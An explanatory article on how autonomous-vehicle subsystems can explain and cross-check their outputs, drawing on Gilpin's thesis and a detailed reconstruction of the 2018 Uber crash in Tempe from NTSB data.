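# Self-explanation and cross-checking of subsystem reports in autonomous vehicles

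## The parts of an autonomous vehicle and what it means for them to explain themselves

An autonomous vehicle relies on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its subsystems have separate jobs, such as processing lidar data, recognizing objects in camera images, planning a path, and working the brakes. Any subsystem can be wrong, and two of them can contradict each other while the car is moving. Research on self-explanation aims to make each subsystem report the reasons for its output along with the output itself. Cross-checking is the related problem of how other parts of the vehicle, and later engineers or crash investigators, can test those reasons for implausibility and contradiction.

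In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) starts from the premise that nobody can test every way a complex machine might fail, and proposes monitoring as a complement to testing before release. Her motivating case is the crash of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian.

### One pedestrian, from laser pulse to brake

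The classical design is a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes them as sensing, localization on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control. The *Perception* page in the documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving stack, lists the messages that pass between such modules, so one can follow a single object through them. Suppose a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, at night.

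An autonomous vehicle first has to sense its surroundings. A lidar unit fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a point cloud, which is a list of the positions in space that reflected the light. The simulated lidar that Gilpin used fired 11 pulses at different elevations for every two degrees of horizontal rotation. At 40 metres, two degrees is a gap of about 1.4 metres, wide enough for a person to stand between two columns of pulses. Commercial units produce far denser point clouds, but these are still lists of positions, with nothing to mark which ones belong to a person. Cameras produce pixels. Radar produces reflections with a speed for each, and it keeps working in rain and fog that obscure a camera's view. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives these complementary strengths as the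 company's reason for using all three sensors.

Detection turns the raw data into candidate objects, and the output depends on the detector. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, a neural network working on the point cloud produces labeled objects in three dimensions. A simpler clustering method groups neighboring points and gives each group a shape but no label. A camera detector may produce only a box in the image, with no position in space.

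Classification attaches a label to each object. Autoware allows twelve labels, including PEDESTRIAN, BICYCLE, CAR and UNKNOWN, each with a probability. The message also carries a separate probability that the object exists. So the pedestrian can reach the next module with an existence probability near 1 and no label above 0.4, which means that something is almost certainly there but its type is unclear.

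Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. Detectors sometimes lose an object for a few frames, and Autoware includes an interpolator that uses the object's track to fill the gap. Prediction then adds possible future paths, each with a confidence value and a series of positions at fixed time steps. The person on the road might have one path that crosses the lane and another that stops at its edge.

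Planning uses these paths, the map and the car's own motion to produce a trajectory for the car. Control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The CAN bus, the vehicle's internal data network, carries these commands and the measurements of what the car did in response. A CAN record in Gilpin's data contains a time stamp, a numeric code and parameter values.

As the vehicle processes data about one person, it represents them as a patch of points, a label with a probability, a numbered track, a set of possible paths, a bend in the car's trajectory and finally a brake value. Engineers chose each format to suit the module that consumes it, but the variety makes the modules' outputs hard to compare. A brake value of zero and a PEDESTRIAN label of 0.7 contradict each other only once somebody translates both into statements about the same thing, such as "a person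 is in the lane" and "the car is proceeding as if the lane were clear". Gilpin therefore argues that the parts need a common language, since otherwise the system may discount vital reasons arbitrarily. The Autoware object message has fields for identity, class, position, velocity, acceleration, paths and shape, but none for a reason.

Some cross-checking already exists in such a stack. Alongside the labeled objects, Autoware sends the planner an obstacle point cloud, which contains every point that belongs to something the car must avoid, whatever it may be. A pedestrian whom the classifier gets wrong can therefore still reach the planner as an obstacle. The tracker also accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each stream, the developer sets whether to trust its reports of an object's size, class and orientation, and whether it may start a new track. The developer is choosing which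 subsystems to believe, but does so in a configuration file before the drive, and the settings stay the same even if a stream starts producing odd detections.

### When one network does the whole job

Modules simplify debugging, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, and engineers can replace one without changing the rest. But information is lost each time one module passes data to another. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that matter little to planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or simplified data that omits something the sensors detected.

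Developers have responded with end-to-end driving, in which they train the whole mapping from sensor input to driving action toward the final driving result. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. In remarks quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief Ashok Elluswamy said the company had used modules "because it was so much easier to debug", but that writing down human values as code had proved too difficult.

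A pure end-to-end network, which turns pixels directly into steering commands, leaves very little to cross-check because it has no detector output to compare with the lidar and no predicted path to compare with the plan. Such networks are becoming rare. Guan and colleagues stress that many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate results, such as occupancy maps and object lists, and train them together with the planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The components exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training, and the model also produces explicit objects and road elements so that other software can check its output during driving. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's two posts give no figures for how often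 that layer intervenes or how often its interventions are correct.

An object list from a jointly trained network is weaker evidence of what the plan depended on than one from a separate module. In a modular stack, the planner receives the object list and little else, so the list shows what the plan depended on. Where the planner also receives embeddings, the plan may depend on information missing from the list, even if the list looks correct. Similarly, driving language models produce sentences about the scene together with a driving plan, but the plan may depend on information that the sentences leave out.

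### Log, report, explanation

Say the car did brake for the pedestrian. Three records of that event might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Log | A column of CAN messages: time stamps, the code for brake pressure, values of 0, 0, 12, 31, 44; the code for wheel speed, with falling values |
| Report | "Brakes applied at 21:14:07.2. Speed fell from 40 km/h to 0 in 2.6 seconds." |
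| Explanation | "Braking began because track 17, labeled pedestrian at 0.7, had a predicted path crossing this lane within two seconds, and the adjacent lane was occupied." |

The log holds raw values. The report, which a subsystem sends to other parts or to a recorder, describes what the subsystem perceived, decided or did. The explanation adds reasons in a form that another part or a person can check. For example, they could check whether track 17 existed, whether its predicted path crossed the lane, and whether there was a car alongside.

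Software can do some of the work of getting from one level to the next. *The Car Can Explain!*, by Sussman and Kagal, describes a two-step method from their MIT project. Their program first smooths a CAN log, finds the moments when values change sharply, and works out how the resulting intervals relate, such as whether the car slowed after the driver braked. This gives a story of the trip. The program then picks an event from the story and explains it with models of the car's mechanics and physics. This explains why the car slowed when the brakes were applied. The reason for braking comes from perception and planning, and a bus log of brake and wheel data does not contain it.

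Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a seminar report, includes a definition from one of the working groups. A representation E of some information is an explanation of X for a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X. Their example is a navigation system that leads a driver off the freeway and straight back on after receiving a message about an accident. The raw message log is a perfect explanation for an engineer but useless to an ordinary driver. The definition depends on the meaning of "understand", which the group leaves to psychology and cognitive science. That works less well when the recipient is a machine such as a braking controller, for which "can check" is probably the best available substitute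 for "understands".

Checking matters because a false explanation can satisfy its audience as well as a true one. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a passenger who asks why the car is leaving the highway. The car could answer that there is a traffic jam ahead, that it has reached its destination, or that it needs fuel. Any of these answers would be plausible, and the passenger cannot tell which is the real reason. According to the paper, some methods deliberately produce rationalizations, which are reasons a human might give in a similar situation, with no claim to match the real decision process.

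### Broken parts and broken cooperation

Gilpin distinguishes two kinds of failure in a machine made of parts. One is a local failure, which occurs within a single subsystem. Her standard example is a vision system that reports a mailbox crossing the street. Knowing that mailboxes don't move is enough to reject that report, without a second sensor.

A cooperation failure arises between subsystems, even when each meets its own specification. Suppose the classifier labels our pedestrian with a probability of 0.6, a reasonable estimate for a dark figure at 40 metres, but the planner ignores all objects below 0.7 because its engineers found that weaker detections were mostly steam and plastic bags. The car does not brake, and inspecting either module alone would reveal no fault. Gilpin interprets the Tempe crash largely as a failure of this type, in which the lidar detected a moving object, the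 vision labels changed, and the mechanism that combined them discarded the object.

The distinction determines where a monitor must be placed. Sussman and Kagal propose local monitors, which check one subsystem's behavior, and non-local monitors, which check a neighborhood of subsystems with a shared task. A local monitor around the planner in the example would not have flagged it.

Setting that threshold of 0.7 means balancing false alarms against misses, a tradeoff that recurs throughout this subject. A false alarm is a warning or detection with nothing real behind it, and a miss is a real object or fault that goes unreported. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better information reduces both. Developers encounter false alarms every day, when cars stop abruptly for nothing, while the misses that matter are rare, so there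 is constant pressure to accept more misses in order to reduce false alarms. Uber's engineers had built in a function called action suppression, which, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, delayed planned braking for one second so that the car would not make extreme maneuvers in response to false alarms.

Monitors can also raise false alarms, by rejecting correct reports, and commit misses, by accepting wrong ones. Both rates have to be very low. A monitor that judges ten reports a second makes 36,000 judgments an hour. Even if it rejects only one correct report in a thousand, the car has to handle about 36 false alarms every hour.

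### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of these ideas is model-based diagnosis, a branch of artificial intelligence that finds faults by reasoning from a model of how a device should work. The program compares the model's predictions with what the device does and looks for components whose failure would explain the mismatch. It needs little or no training data, which makes it appealing for faults that have never happened before. Gilpin had worked at the Palo Alto Research Center, where she learned from Johan de Kleer, one of the method's founders. At MIT, Gerald Sussman and Lalana Kagal supervised her thesis.

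Gilpin added an organization modeled on human committees. An institution gives each kind of work to a committee rather than to a lone expert. The members watch one another's work, and together they can correct a colleague's mistakes or expel the colleague. A supervisor sets the goals, and if the supervisor misbehaves, the members can complain to a higher committee. Gilpin concedes that this is less efficient than giving each job to one person, but claims that it is more robust because a single bad member has trouble wrecking the mission. In the vehicle, a monitor with its own rules checks each subsystem, and an explanation synthesizer takes the supervisor's place when the accounts conflict. The analogy is weakened by the fact that committees catch errors when their members err independently, while two neural networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same dark figure at the same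 moment.

In Europe the idea grew out of software engineering. Blumreiter and colleagues adapted a control loop that IBM had devised for self-adapting computer systems. In their version, MAB-EX, the system monitors its own data and commands, analyzes whether anything calls for an explanation, builds one from a model that links events to causes, and explains it in a form that suits the recipient, whether an engineer, an end user or another subsystem. In their example, a car has to wait at roadworks although its own lane looks free. The explanation is that an oncoming car is already in the narrow stretch and an emergency vehicle has registered to come through. They acknowledge that the causal model is the weak point. In its simplest version, people write it by hand and it covers only the situations they foresaw, but the situations that most need explaining tend to be unforeseen. MAB-EX can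 add a new behavior to the model later, but this delays the explanation.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies across many kinds of machine and finds that most approaches are still conceptual and that the field has no standard way to evaluate an explanation. It also distinguishes self-explanation from explainable AI and self-diagnosis. Explainable AI gives insight into how an AI model works, while self-explanation concerns the behavior of a whole system and may not require examining the model's inner workings. Self-diagnosis finds faults but need not explain them to anyone.

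The explanations have three uses, with competing requirements. Other subsystems can use them while the car is driving, but need them within a fraction of a second and in machine-readable form. Gilpin considers this use, explanation for the machine itself, the novel part of her work. Engineers can use them to find out which part to fix, and they have days to do so and want detail. Investigators need them after a crash, when police, insurers and the people harmed want to know who or what was accountable. These explanations must be simple enough for a layperson and, as Sussman and Kagal insist, backed by rigorous detail. Gilpin also wants a vehicle's explanations to be open to challenge in an adversarial proceeding, where one side has a strong incentive to look for an answer that only sounds right.

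## The 2018 Tempe crash as the vehicle's data recorded it

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

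Nearly all the evidence about the software comes from Uber. The company gave investigators the ADS data and a playback of it. The chief of staff of its self-driving unit was also one of three members of the group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study that preceded the final report. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders separately recorded the car's motion, and their data matched Uber's, but they did not record how the software labeled Herzberg or the path it predicted for her.

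### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence, slightly condensed here.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label, and the sensor behind it | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
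| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the Volvo's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between left lane and static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the Volvo's lane |
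| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the Volvo's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Still in the Volvo's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel, disengaging the ADS |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The ADS had planned the earlier drop in speed 3.6 seconds before impact, for a right turn at the next intersection. Someone with only the speed log could easily conclude that the car had slowed in response to Herzberg.

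In the NTSB's table, every label after the first is based on lidar, and none is based on a camera. This doesn't quite fit Gilpin's reading, in which the vision labels changed. The cameras may still have contributed, because the software combined all three kinds of sensor when it classified objects. The NTSB is also inconsistent about which sensors detected Herzberg first. According to its analysis, radar, lidar and camera all detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its table lists only radar at that point, with lidar following at 5.2 seconds.

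The table shows that radar and lidar gave different labels in the first half second, but neither ever gave the label "pedestrian". After that, the conflict was mostly between newer and older lidar-based labels for the same person. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a law article, describes the crash more broadly than the table supports, as a conflict between sensors over whether a pedestrian was in front of the car.

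Press coverage from 2018 has slightly different numbers because it relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of that May. The *Preliminary Report* puts the first detection about 6 seconds before impact, with the vehicle traveling at 43 mph, and the system's determination that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. It lists the labels as unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle. It also describes a system that could not alert the operator, whereas the final report records an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

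### Three design choices

The ADS predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label, and the tracking history consisted of the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of following that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position doesn't show direction, so each relabeling removed the evidence that Herzberg was walking from the left-turn lanes toward the right-hand curb.

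Lost history can't be the whole explanation, though. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for the final second of that time the predicted path stayed in the left lane. *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique by the human-factors expert Green, puts the pedestrian's walking speed at 6.32 feet per second, so she moved almost two metres sideways in that second. The goal attached to "bicycle" seems to have outweighed her tracked positions in the prediction. At 1.5 seconds, the ADS planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

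The pedestrian label might not have helped much either. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate the person's path from their velocity if the label persisted. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock.

Action suppression was the second choice. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the ADS detected an emergency, the one-second delay gave it time to recheck the hazard and look for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the final report records no alert when suppression began, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account. The Volvo covered about 19 metres during the delay.

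Uber also ruled out emergency braking that could only make a collision less severe. If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the ADS braked to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The delay began only when stopping in time already required harder braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car was closer still. The ADS could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the hazard moved or the software found another path.

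The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a developmental system prone to false alarms, but found that the ban on braking to reduce the severity of a crash increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later dropped both the delay and the ban and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence about a car traveling at 45 mph.

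### When full braking would still have worked

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking with constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². At 44.6 mph, which is 19.9 m/s, the stopping distance is 19.9²/(2 × 9.0), or 22 metres.

The ADS could not brake like that because its jerk limit meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car slows by only 4.9 m/s in that time. Its stopping distance in metres from a speed of *v* m/s was therefore 1.4*v* − 2.3 + (*v* − 4.9)²/14. The NTSB gives the first two distances to the impact point below, and the others come from adding up the recorded speeds over time.

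| Seconds before impact | Metres left | Metres needed, full braking | Metres needed, ADS limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | 22 | 41 |
| 3.9 | 74 | 22 | 42 |
| 2.5 | 48 | 22 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 21 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 18 | 36 |

Full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun at least 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking at 1.2 seconds would also have been enough in theory, but with less than two metres to spare and no allowance for the time brakes take to engage. Within its own limits, the ADS would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact at the latest, one second before it recognized the emergency.

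The NTSB gives a stricter deadline for an attentive driver, saying one could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or about 2.1 seconds before impact. The real deadline for applying the brakes was roughly a second later, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The NTSB seems to have simply subtracted the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the time to impact.

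If the ADS had braked to its limits from 1.2 seconds before impact, with no suppression and no ban, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 31 and 35 mph, because its jerk limit would have made deceleration build up so slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The jerk limit gets less attention than action suppression, but on these numbers it made a large difference to the impact speed.

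The car didn't have to stop to miss Herzberg, either. Police calculated that braking by the operator would have given her another 0.57 seconds, Phoenix New Times reported. She would have walked 2.64 feet in that time and needed only 2.1 to clear the car. Volvo found the same effect when it simulated its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever the ADS was engaged. The Volvo system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, a standard XC90 also either missed a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

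The two companies kept Volvo's system off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems.

### What each subsystem could truthfully have reported

At 5.6 seconds before impact, radar could have reported an object about 107 metres ahead in the left-turn lanes, probably a vehicle, with an estimated speed. Lidar had not yet detected anything, and the planner could have reported a clear path. These reports gave little to dispute, since a vehicle in a turn lane is plausible. The first visible disagreement came at 5.2 seconds, when lidar detected an unknown object whose speed the software could not determine, although radar had already estimated one.

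At 2.5 seconds before impact, the classifier could have reported that it had labeled the object a bicycle only a tenth of a second earlier, after alternating between vehicle and unknown for the previous second. The tracker could have reported that it had just set aside the object's past positions. Prediction could have reported a path along the left lane, based mainly on the assumption that bicycles follow lanes, and planning could have reported a clear path and a slowdown for the right turn.

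At that point, the car's data contained two contradictions. The object's label had changed between vehicle and bicycle, so at least some of the labels were wrong. Its recorded positions ran across the lanes, while its predicted path ran along them. With 48 metres left, even the ADS's gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the collision. Gilpin later tested an explanation synthesizer on a simulated version of this crash.

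Such a check is easy to design in hindsight. The NTSB gives no figures for how often labels alternated on ordinary drives, and Uber's fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times. If steam, shrubs and parked bicycles routinely caused the same alternation, a monitor that braked at every relabeling would have been unusable. Comparing positions with the predicted path seems more promising because it doesn't need a correct label, but its false alarm rate is also unknown.

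At 1.2 seconds before impact, perception and prediction finally agreed that something was in the Volvo's lane and the car was about to hit it. The planner could have reported that its steering plan no longer worked, and the braking function that it was withholding hard braking under the suppression rule. These reports would have been faithful explanations, but they would not have helped Herzberg, because the fault now lay in the rule itself, which the software was following correctly. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

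### The operator and the company

Uber's design relied on the operator whenever the software reached its limits. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not been using either of her phones. The interface data showed no interaction with the tablet during the last 19 minutes, and records from a streaming service showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact.

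An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, but how easily is disputed. Tempe police calculated that she could have reacted 143 feet from Herzberg and stopped 42.6 feet short of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Green objects that the police used a sight distance of 637 feet, measured with a stand-in at a place Herzberg would not yet have reached. Applying the same corrections to the 350 feet in the final report leaves about 79 feet, or 1.2 seconds of travel. The evidence fits the NTSB's more cautious finding better than the police figure. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and respond, and concluded only that this was "likely" to have been enough.

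The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the decline in people's attention when they supervise a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

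The company had weakened its checks on people as well as on software. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, partly to run more cars. Cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the ADS and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

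The agency named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, given how much the agency wrote in its own analysis about the loss of vigilance on a route she had completed dozens of times. His objection has merit, since the agency also wrote there that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), and the company settled the family's civil case out of court.

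## Turning subsystem data into explanations that other parts can check

To report that it had set aside Herzberg's past positions, the Tempe car's tracker would have needed software that could turn this internal event into a statement, with reasons, that the planner or an investigator could test. Researchers have developed such explanations most fully for a simpler subject, the car's own motion. Gilpin wrote a program that reads a vehicle's bus log after a drive and explains what the car did. It follows Sussman and Kagal's two steps, first building a story of the trip and then explaining one event in it.

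### From a bus log to the explanation of a skid

Gilpin and her collaborators built a simulated car in a game engine and drove it around a model of a Massachusetts highway off-ramp until it went into an oversteering skid, in which the rear wheels lose grip but the front wheels don't. The simulator logged nine readings every 0.005 seconds, or 1,800 a second.

To build the story, the program applies short rules that find the intervals in which the driver was braking, accelerating or turning. It then relates the intervals to one another with Allen's interval algebra, a list of the ways two stretches of time can be arranged, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". Braking during a turn can in this way become a single "interval of interest". The summary of one skid includes these entries:

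| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:10:25.33 | Speed 60.3 mph, heading 321° |
| 18:10:26.50 | Driver brakes at 0.35, steers at 5.0 |
| 18:10:27.87 | Speed 52.1 mph, heading 354° |
| 18:10:29.97 | Driver brakes at 0.90, steers at 9.3 |
| 18:10:30.01 | Wheel-rate monitor detects a skid |
| 18:10:30.04 | Speed 0.0 mph, heading 28° |
| 18:10:32.93 | Speed 0.2 mph, heading 129° |
| 18:10:38.67 | Stopped |

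The full summary replaces some 24,000 readings with 13 lines. It also contains an unexplained conflict. The recorded speed is zero just after the skid begins, yet the heading changes by another 101 degrees in the next 2.9 seconds. Either the car was spinning almost on the spot or the speed reading was wrong.

Any mistake in the interval rules affects everything that follows. The thesis defines a brake reading of 0 as brakes off, but its rule for finding braking intervals treats 0 as brakes on. One of these is presumably an error. A program that followed the wrong one would treat every stretch without braking as braking, and would still produce fluent explanations with premises attached.

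The program next discards most of the numbers and records only whether each quantity is increasing, decreasing, not changing or changing in an unknown way during each interval. Johan de Kleer set out the arithmetic for these qualitative descriptions in his doctoral thesis. Two increases add up to an increase, but the sum of an increase and a decrease is unknown because it depends on which is larger.

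The qualitative values then enter a model of the car made of propagators. A propagator is a small program that monitors a few shared storage cells. When the contents of some cells imply something about another, it writes the conclusion there. In the model of a tire, one propagator passes the direction of change in air pressure to friction, and another passes the opposite direction to the wheel's rotation rate. Falling pressure therefore implies faster rotation, because it lowers the axle and reduces the wheel's effective radius. Propagators can also infer inputs from outputs, but Gilpin warns that not every rule is safe to reverse. For example, braking slows the wheels, but they may also slow because the car is going uphill.

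Each cell keeps a record of where its value came from. When asked about the hydraulic pressure in the antilock brakes, the program reports that the pressure is increasing, that it derived this by adding the changes in front brake pressure and the brake booster, and that the starting premise was a brake change in the logged interval. These dependency records make the result checkable. If the brake sensor later turns out to have been faulty, an engineer can find every conclusion that depends on it and keep the rest.

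For the skid itself, this mechanical model is no use, since it can only describe the wheels as turning faster or slower. A separate physics model calculates the forces on each wheel from the car's acceleration and compares them with a traction threshold. Its explanation begins with the rear-wheel force, which decreased and had a magnitude beyond the threshold. The rear wheels therefore lost traction, so the friction where the tires meet the road "MUST HAVE decreased", and so must the normal forces, which press the tires onto the road. A final line confirms that this is consistent with the accelerometers. (The explanation probably belongs to a different run from the summary in the table. The headings there show a right turn, while the explanation has the load shifting onto the right front wheel, as it would in a left turn.)

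Gilpin also gives the program's explanation of a safe left turn. Its qualitative values are the same as in the skid for every wheel except the right rear, whose load increases in the turn and decreases in the skid. So only one word and one numeric threshold distinguish an ordinary turn from a loss of control, which is why the physics model cannot be purely qualitative.

"MUST HAVE" is also too strong. A tire can lose its grip because less weight presses on it or because the road is slippery, but the printed chain of reasons includes only the first cause, so it would give the wrong explanation on a patch of ice. The accelerometer check might catch the error, but Gilpin tested the method only in simulation. She also notes that the two models cannot combine their conclusions, so the program could not work out whether a car is slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The program would also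 need optimizing before it could run during a drive, she writes.

### Describing what the lidar detected

Bus data cover the car itself. For objects around it, Gilpin wrote an interpreter that turns lidar points into statements about size, position and movement. It looks for a run of neighboring pulses that all hit something, and takes the two ends of the run as the object's edges. If the edges are at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ and the angle between them is *θ*, the width *x* follows from the law of cosines:

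*x*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*d*₁*d*₂ cos *θ*

A car two metres wide and four metres away spans 29 degrees, or about 15 columns of pulses at the simulated lidar's spacing of two degrees. Because the program uses this width to classify the object, it can explain its classification by reporting that the object is too wide to be a pedestrian. Gilpin points out that this would help with a person walking a bicycle, even if no such person appeared in the training data, because the car would still detect a moving object about two metres wide.

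That is nearly the Tempe case, but the geometry is much less favorable at a distance. When Herzberg was 48 metres away, a width of two metres would have spanned about 2.4 degrees, which is one or two columns of the simulated lidar. The lidar used to record nuScenes, a public collection of drives, has 32 beams that each take 1,084 points per rotation. Each beam at the right height would have put about seven points across her.

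But the method did not work better with more points. The edge finder relies on gaps, meaning pulses that hit nothing, and a nuScenes scene has only 40 to 50 of those among 34,688 points. It found about half the objects, missed distant ones and merged neighboring objects. Gilpin therefore switched to describing the bounding boxes that come with the nuScenes data. One pedestrian's description was "to the right, far away, small, slowly moving".

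This is much easier than interpreting lidar. One record in the thesis lists an adult pedestrian with a height of 1.642 metres and a single lidar point. One point isn't enough to determine a height, so that information came with the box. On the road, a neural network would have to supply the boxes, and its mistakes would carry over into the descriptions.

Verbal descriptions also omit numbers that can matter a great deal. In Tempe, Uber's ADS had 48 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within its own limits. "Far away" covers both distances, so a planner that received only the description could not determine whether there was still room to brake. An explanation for another subsystem needs to include the measurement with the word, or at least a pointer to it.

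### Putting everything into triples

People can read descriptions like "the rear wheels lost traction" and "far away, small, slowly moving", but software can't easily compare them, so Gilpin has the subsystems express their output as symbolic triples of subject, relation and value. Her reasonableness monitors, which check one subsystem at a time, use the Resource Description Framework, a web standard for such triples.

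She tried the format on a small robot car that treated colored cones as traffic lights. The car's explanation for stopping contains triples such as (self, isMoving, true) and (red, means, stop), each labeled with its origin. The first came from the car's own state and the second from a store of commonsense knowledge. A driving rule then produced (red, indicates, stop). A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can see whether the error is in perception, background knowledge or the rule.

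For the Tempe crash, 2.5 seconds before impact, one could write the tracker's positions as (object, moves, toward right curb) and the predicted path as (object, moves, along left lane). The subject and relation match but the values differ, so a simple program can find the conflict with no information about how tracking or prediction works. The teams must agree on relation names beforehand, because if one had used "moves" and another "hasPath", the program would have found nothing to compare. Both reports must also refer to the same object, and matching objects between sensors is itself a common source of error.

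A bare triple cannot record a time or a probability. "Pedestrian, 0.7" becomes (object, is, pedestrian), which looks as certain as a label at 0.99. A more basic problem is that, as Gilpin notes, a triple in this standard cannot refer to another triple. An explanation needs such references because it states that one statement holds because of another. Her later system-wide design gives each triple an index number so that reasons can refer to it.

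### When to explain, and which component does it

In the Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain loop (MAB-EX) of Blumreiter and colleagues, the analysis step calls for an explanation when somebody asks or when the behavior looks unusual. In their roadworks example, the loop monitors only which lane the car is in and whether a roadside controller has let it enter the narrow stretch. It produces an explanation only when the car approaches in the lane that looks free and the controller refuses entry.

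One of two proposed ways to build the explanation uses a tree with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible causes as branches. Each branch has a condition that software can test and a sentence to give the driver if the condition holds. Engineers can add such a tree without changing the car's software, but it identifies only plausible causes, because a condition may be true even when the car stopped for another reason.

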